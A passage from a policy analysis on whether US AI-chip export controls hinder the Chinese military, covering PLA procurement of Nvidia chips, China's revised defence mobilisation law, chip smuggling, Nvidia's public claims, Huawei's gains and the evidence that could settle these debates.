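No public record shows a laboratory training on an Nvidia chip that a military buyer had declined, so any benefit to laboratories is inferred, and it is probably small. Military buyers often get restricted chips in small batches through intermediaries, while a laboratory needs thousands of matching chips in one cluster. Laboratories also cannot freely buy the Nvidia chips that state data centres have stopped ordering, because the government discourages private companies from buying them too. TrendForce reports that local governments are helping ByteDance,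 Alibaba and Tencent with electricity costs, which rose after Beijing told companies to stop using Nvidia's AI chips.

China's military also still buys Nvidia chips. In the procurement documents that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed, it most often sought American computing power by buying chips directly. Each chip it buys is one that a Chinese company might have bought instead, but the known quantities are too small to make much difference to a large training run.

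The military has its own reason not to deprive the laboratories of chips. Commercial companies build China's most capable models, and military units then adopt them. If the military took 10,000 accelerators from DeepSeek, it would have more computing power now but might have a weaker model to use next year.

### What could happen in a crisis

In a war, the military could need far more computing power than it buys in peacetime, and civilian data centres would be the quickest source. A new accelerator takes months to make, but a data centre that already has power and working software could start running military programs within days, without anyone moving the hardware.

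Chinese law seems to allow the state to take chips from AI laboratories for defence. The revised defence mobilisation law took effect on 1 October 2026. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) says the law covers requisition and expropriation of civilian resources. Requisition is the temporary use of property, and expropriation generally means taking ownership. The April draft of the law defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other goods that organisations or individuals own or use. It exempts household necessities, homes and the essential property of care institutions. The draft does not mention data centres, but they fit the definition and none of the exemptions.

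Under the draft, the national legislature's standing committee decides on mobilisation, but the government and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, may act first if a direct threat requires it. Local governments may requisition property only when reserves cannot meet the need in time. A company that refuses can be fined and made to comply.

Thorne (2024), in *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, describes how a requisition works. A military unit sends a request up its chain of command, government offices look for a suitable resource, and the government orders the owner to provide it. The owner can claim compensation for direct economic losses, which would probably cover damaged equipment but perhaps not the business a laboratory lost because its next model was late.

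Several accounts treat the 2026 revision as a large expansion of state power. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* cites a briefing by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, which argues that the power to expropriate is new and that Beijing might use the law short of war. The claim that the power is new is weakened by Article 51 of the National Defence Law, which already allowed the state to "expropriate or requisition" equipment and facilities for mobilisation. OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), an analysis from a Polish think tank, concludes that the revision makes the state significantly more able to mobilise technological and digital resources quickly, but does not revolutionise the system.

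China has far more computing power than a military would need to run language models. China Daily gives the country's "intelligent computing capacity" in March 2026 as 1.882 million petaflops, or 1.9 × 10²¹ operations a second. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as such figures usually do, it is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. A thousand servers, each running a full DeepSeek model on eight Ascend 910Cs, would use about 0.3% of that capacity, so the state could supply them without stopping any laboratory's work.

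Retraining models on battlefield data, running simulations or searching for software flaws could take much more computing power. For this work, the military might prefer a large training cluster to the same number of chips scattered across many sites, because the cluster's chips are already linked. The laboratory could save its model and resume later, so it would lose little finished work, but its training run would stop for as long as the military kept the cluster.

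The state may not be able to do this smoothly, because officials would first have to know what each data centre contains. The mobilisation system keeps an index of more than 4,000 types of resource, including AI technologies, but Thorne found that the surveys behind it had long been unreliable and that units often received something other than what they had requested. China's industry ministry announced in September 2026 that it could now monitor computing power nationwide, so computing power may be easier to track than most resources.

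China's drone industry suggests that industrial capacity does not always turn easily into military supply. China has about 70% of the world's capacity to make drones, but researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that the industry could meet only 60% of the country's wartime needs, according to Domino Theory. Domino Theory attributes the shortfall mainly to the difficulty of mobilising civilian companies.

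A war would probably hurt the laboratories even if the military left their data centres alone. The laboratories could lose access to the chips they rent abroad and their supply of smuggled chips, and factories would have to put military production first.

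## Do export controls on AI chips hold back the Chinese military?

US export controls on AI chips have almost no effect on the Chinese weapons now in service. The controls have made it slower and harder for the PLA to buy American chips, and they may delay some military AI over the next few years by slowing the commercial laboratories whose models the PLA uses. Analysts disagree most about the long run, because the controls also help Huawei win customers.

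The controls apply to the whole of China because narrower rules failed. Before 2022, American companies could not sell chips to Chinese military users. They generally complied, but resellers inside China still supplied the military. Gregory Allen of CSIS argues that this made a nationwide ban overdue. Both parties in Congress support restrictions. In January 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block AI chip exports, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

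### Slower and dearer purchases

The direct argument for the controls starts with PLA units' demand for American chips. If a ban leaves fewer sellers and forces buyers to use intermediaries, each purchase takes longer and costs more, so the PLA ends up with less computing power. John Costello, who wrote WireScreen's study of military tenders, holds this view.

Costello's best example is the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the PLA's Cyberspace Force. After the 2022 and 2023 controls, some of its tenders for American hardware failed and it had to reissue them in another form. Other buyers lowered their technical requirements. Costello told The New York Times that the military took about a year to adapt, partly by finding new kinds of supplier and hiding its own role. But tenders also fail for reasons unrelated to export controls, and Costello's examples do not show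 how often they failed before the controls.

The extra cost matters little for small purchases. If a chip costs $60,000 on the black market instead of $30,000, the laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s would pay $480,000 more, which a military with a budget of more than $200 billion can easily afford. A year's delay is a bigger problem, since many of the PLA's AI projects have deadlines of three to six months.

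### Slowing the commercial laboratories

McFaul and Bresnick argue more broadly that if a shortage of American chips slows China's commercial laboratories, it also slows the military, even if no military unit buys a restricted chip. They reason that these laboratories, rather than the government, build China's most capable models, and that the PLA adopts those models.

There is good evidence that the PLA adopts commercial models. The Anhui unit requested a cyber range using DeepSeek only about two months after DeepSeek-R1 was released. American hardware also played a large part in building such models. According to The Wire China, Epoch AI found that of 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024, developers trained more than 90% on Western chips. The House Select Committee on China obtained documents showing that Nvidia gave DeepSeek extensive technical support.

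The controls probably also slow the laboratories. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called the gap in computing power "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*). A lack of money also holds back the start-ups, so the controls probably account for only part of the seven or eight months by which Chinese models trail.

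Whether a delay in AI models also delays military systems is less certain. Suppose a targeting system needs two years of work on sensors, networks and testing. Engineers can build it around an existing model and swap in a better one at the end. If the better model comes out seven months late but still within the two years, the system is finished on time.

A delay in getting better models does more harm in tasks that existing models do badly. Chinese models already translate well, so a unit that needs translations loses little by waiting for the next model. Chinese models are much weaker than the best American ones at hacking, as the tests of Kimi K3 showed, so the PLA's cyber units would gain more from a stronger model.

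The PLA also has procurement problems that better models would not solve. In February 2026 it banned Shanxi 100 Trust, a prominent supplier of DeepSeek-based systems, from military contracts for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents. Charles Sun, a policy analyst, describes the case in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article in The Diplomat, and adds that purges have removed more than 100 senior officers, many of them over corruption in procurement. If the PLA cannot tell which suppliers' systems work, that may hold it back more than the quality of the models does.

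### Weapons that need no restricted chips

Critics of the controls point out that most of China's existing weapons use older chips that Chinese factories can make. Harjani concludes that the controls restrict only a small part of what the PLA could use in a war today. Even Bresnick, who supports the controls, accepts that returning to stricter ones would not threaten all of China's military AI plans.

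This argument is sound for the chips inside missiles, radars and most drones, but it does not cover the chips in data centres used to simulate weapons and process intelligence.

### Small needs and many suppliers

In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025), Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, extends the argument to data centres. He argues that advanced chips only make AI cheaper, that China can make up for weaker chips with better software, more hardware and more electricity, and that it would willingly pay extra for military systems. On this view, the controls raise the military's costs without denying it anything important.

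Kumar is probably right about orders as small as those in the public tenders, because a few Chinese accelerators can do much of the work. A unit that insists on Nvidia chips can turn to smugglers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identifies several routes by which restricted chips probably still reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. A Reuters review, cited by AsiaOne, found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects that use restricted Nvidia chips. The largest published military contract, at $55 million, is less than 2% of that total.

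Tighter enforcement would have trouble cutting off a buyer as small as the Chinese military. The median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. If the authorities had stopped 90% of them, the remaining 14,000 would still be nearly four times the number in the largest military contract, even if every server in that contract was full of accelerators. Other Chinese buyers would compete for those chips, but the military could outbid most of them.

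Kumar's argument is much weaker for the laboratories, because China cannot quickly end a shortage of high-bandwidth memory and advanced wafers by spending more. Huawei has raised its prices sharply and still cannot fill its orders. The benefits of the most advanced models have also kept growing, although Kumar saw signs in December 2025 that they were levelling off. Based on the US government's test scores, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 12 times what GPT-5's were eight months earlier.

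The controls can therefore do little to stop the military from getting a few hundred chips, but they can slow a laboratory that needs 100,000. So the case for the controls depends mainly on McFaul and Bresnick's indirect argument.

### Would the PLA rely on American chips?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that Washington need not worry about military use of his company's products because the PLA would avoid them anyway. "They simply can't rely on it", he told CNN in July 2025, because Washington could limit the supply at any time (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia's Huang Says China's Military Unlikely to Use US AI Chips*, 2025). According to Tom's Hardware, he added that China already had plenty of computing power, including its own supercomputers.

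A month later Nvidia went further, telling Tom's Hardware that China "won't and never has relied on American chips for government operations".

The procurement record contradicts this if "relied on" means "used". Nearly all the AI chips in the 2020 contracts that CSET studied were American, and a request for a server with Nvidia H20s dates from July 2025, the month of Huang's interview.

Huang's reasoning also fits weapons better than data centres. A missile that stays in production for 20 years needs a steady supply of the same chip, so relying on a foreign supplier is a serious risk. A chip in a data centre keeps working after Washington bans further sales, and a unit that uses it to crack passwords can switch to another chip later. Moreover, the risk Huang describes comes from the export controls. If Washington promised never to restrict sales, and Beijing believed it, the PLA would have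 less reason to avoid Nvidia.

Responding to the procurement evidence, an Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" to say the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" (graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI). The spokesperson also said China had enough domestic chips for its military "with millions to spare".

Nvidia is right that the known orders are far smaller than the clusters that train frontier models, but both of its figures are doubtful. The A100, A800, H100 and H800 appear 322 times in WireScreen's records, which would mean hundreds of chips even at one chip each. Some purchases may be recorded twice, and none of the records proves delivery, so fewer may have arrived. The claim that there are millions of chips to spare could be true only if it includes simpler chips. All Chinese companies together will make only about 2 million AI accelerators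 in 2026, and commercial customers are waiting for them.

Small quantities of chips can also be useful. The PLA unit that wanted to crack passwords asked for only four servers, according to The New York Times.

Huang has since become less certain. House lawmakers questioned him for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026, and he mostly answered that he did not know or could not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. His answers do not show that the PLA depends on Nvidia, but they leave little support for his earlier assurances.

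### The claim that controls backfire

Some critics argue on commercial grounds that the controls make China stronger. They say that Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which uses the money to improve its chips and then competes with American companies abroad. Huang said in May 2026 that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. He has an interest in the argument because it favours letting Nvidia sell to China. Kumar reaches the same conclusion but doubts that American companies could win back the market even if Washington lifted the controls.

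Huawei has gained customers, including ByteDance, but it can't immediately make more chips for them because its output is limited by the supply of memory and wafers. For now, the extra demand mostly raises Huawei's prices and profits. China benefits later, as Huawei invests those profits and its customers find faults in its software.

Sun makes a military version of the argument, which he calls the "export control paradox". He argues that the controls draw private companies into building military AI. Because Nvidia chips are hard to get, private companies that want state contracts have turned to Huawei's processors. This makes them more dependent on the government for computing power, which gives them more reason to show their loyalty, and military work is a visible way to do so.

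Sun's evidence is that private companies win most of the contracts and that some, like 100 Trust, advertise their Chinese components. This does not show that the controls were the cause. Sun himself also argues that because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, the advantage goes to companies that can quickly turn them into working systems, which small private firms are good at. Those firms might have won the same contracts using Nvidia chips. The money is also enough reason to seek military contracts, without any wish to prove loyalty.

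### What Beijing had already planned

China set out to replace foreign chips long before the United States restricted AI accelerators in 2022. Allen notes that Beijing announced more than $100 billion in semiconductor subsidies in 2014 and made replacing imports a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. According to Harjani, the state's main chip investment fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and 200 billion in 2019, then set a target of 300 billion for a third round in 2023. The 2019 increase came before the AI chip controls but after American sanctions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei.

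However, the PLA was still buying American AI chips in 2020, six years after the subsidies. It moved to Huawei after the controls, though Huawei's chips also improved in those years. Most likely, Beijing had already decided to build a domestic supply, and the controls made customers switch to it sooner.

Beijing's response when Washington relaxed the rules supports this reading. It discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025 and blocked the H200 in early 2026, so Beijing itself now protects part of Huawei's market. Bresnick argues that further controls will add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency, because Beijing expects Washington to restrict chips again whatever it allows today. Kumar could cite the same events as proof that the damage is permanent. Both agree that selling chips now would not make China abandon Huawei, but only Bresnick concludes that Washington should keep the controls.

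### Three time horizons

Much of the disagreement comes from people talking about different periods.

The controls make almost no difference to weapons already in service, because these contain chips that China can make or already has. Jennifer Kavanagh, a military analyst, said in December 2024 that new controls would not stop technologies on track for 2027 (Defense Priorities' *China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say* (2024)). US intelligence agencies believe that Xi has told the PLA to be ready by that year for an operation against Taiwan.

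The controls could affect Chinese military AI over the next few years because China is still working out how to use AI in war. The Pentagon assesses that the PLA is still developing the concepts and capabilities for what it calls "intelligentized warfare", according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. The effect is probably largest in cyber operations and other work that needs the strongest models or a lot of computing power. A reasonable guess is a delay of a few months to a year, based on how long the military took to adapt its purchasing and how far Chinese models lag, though some systems may not be delayed at all.

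Kavanagh thought the 2024 controls were probably aimed mainly at capabilities that would be ready in 2035. Harjani also expects the controls to hold the PLA back in the long term, as its demand for AI chips grows while China still lacks EUV machines. China lacks these machines because of controls on chipmaking equipment, which limit how many chips Huawei can deliver to the customers it gains from a ban on Nvidia's chips. Someone who accepts the argument that banning Nvidia's chips backfires can therefore still support the equipment controls.

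Bresnick calls export controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". If that is right, their value depends on how the US military uses that time, and on whether the delay outweighs the drawbacks Kumar lists, including lost sales and Chinese retaliation.

### Evidence that would distinguish the views

Better records could settle several of these disputes.

| Question | Useful evidence | Result that would support the controls | Result that would count against them |
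|---|---|---|---|
| Do controls delay military purchases? | Failure rates and delivery times of PLA tenders before and after October 2022 | Only tenders for restricted chips got worse | Tenders for unrestricted equipment got worse by as much |
| Do slower laboratories slow the military? | The dates when units start using new models in real operations | Units adopt each new model soon after its release | Units keep using old models because of poor data, testing or integration |
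| Do controls speed up Huawei? | Huawei's output and software quality when Nvidia can and cannot sell in China | Progress depends on memory supply and state funding | Progress is faster when Nvidia is absent |
| Do controls push private firms into military work? | The bidding history of individual companies | Firms bid as often before losing access to Nvidia as after | Firms begin bidding after they lose access |

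Nvidia's H200 sales in the quarter to October 2026, and the halt that followed, offer a small test of Huang's claim that the PLA avoids American hardware. The claim would look weaker if the PLA asked for fewer Huawei chips while H200s were on sale. Researchers may not be able to check, because the PLA has taken many procurement notices offline. Sun warns that Beijing, which has already restricted foreign access to company registers and court records, could also restrict access to the remaining military procurement data.
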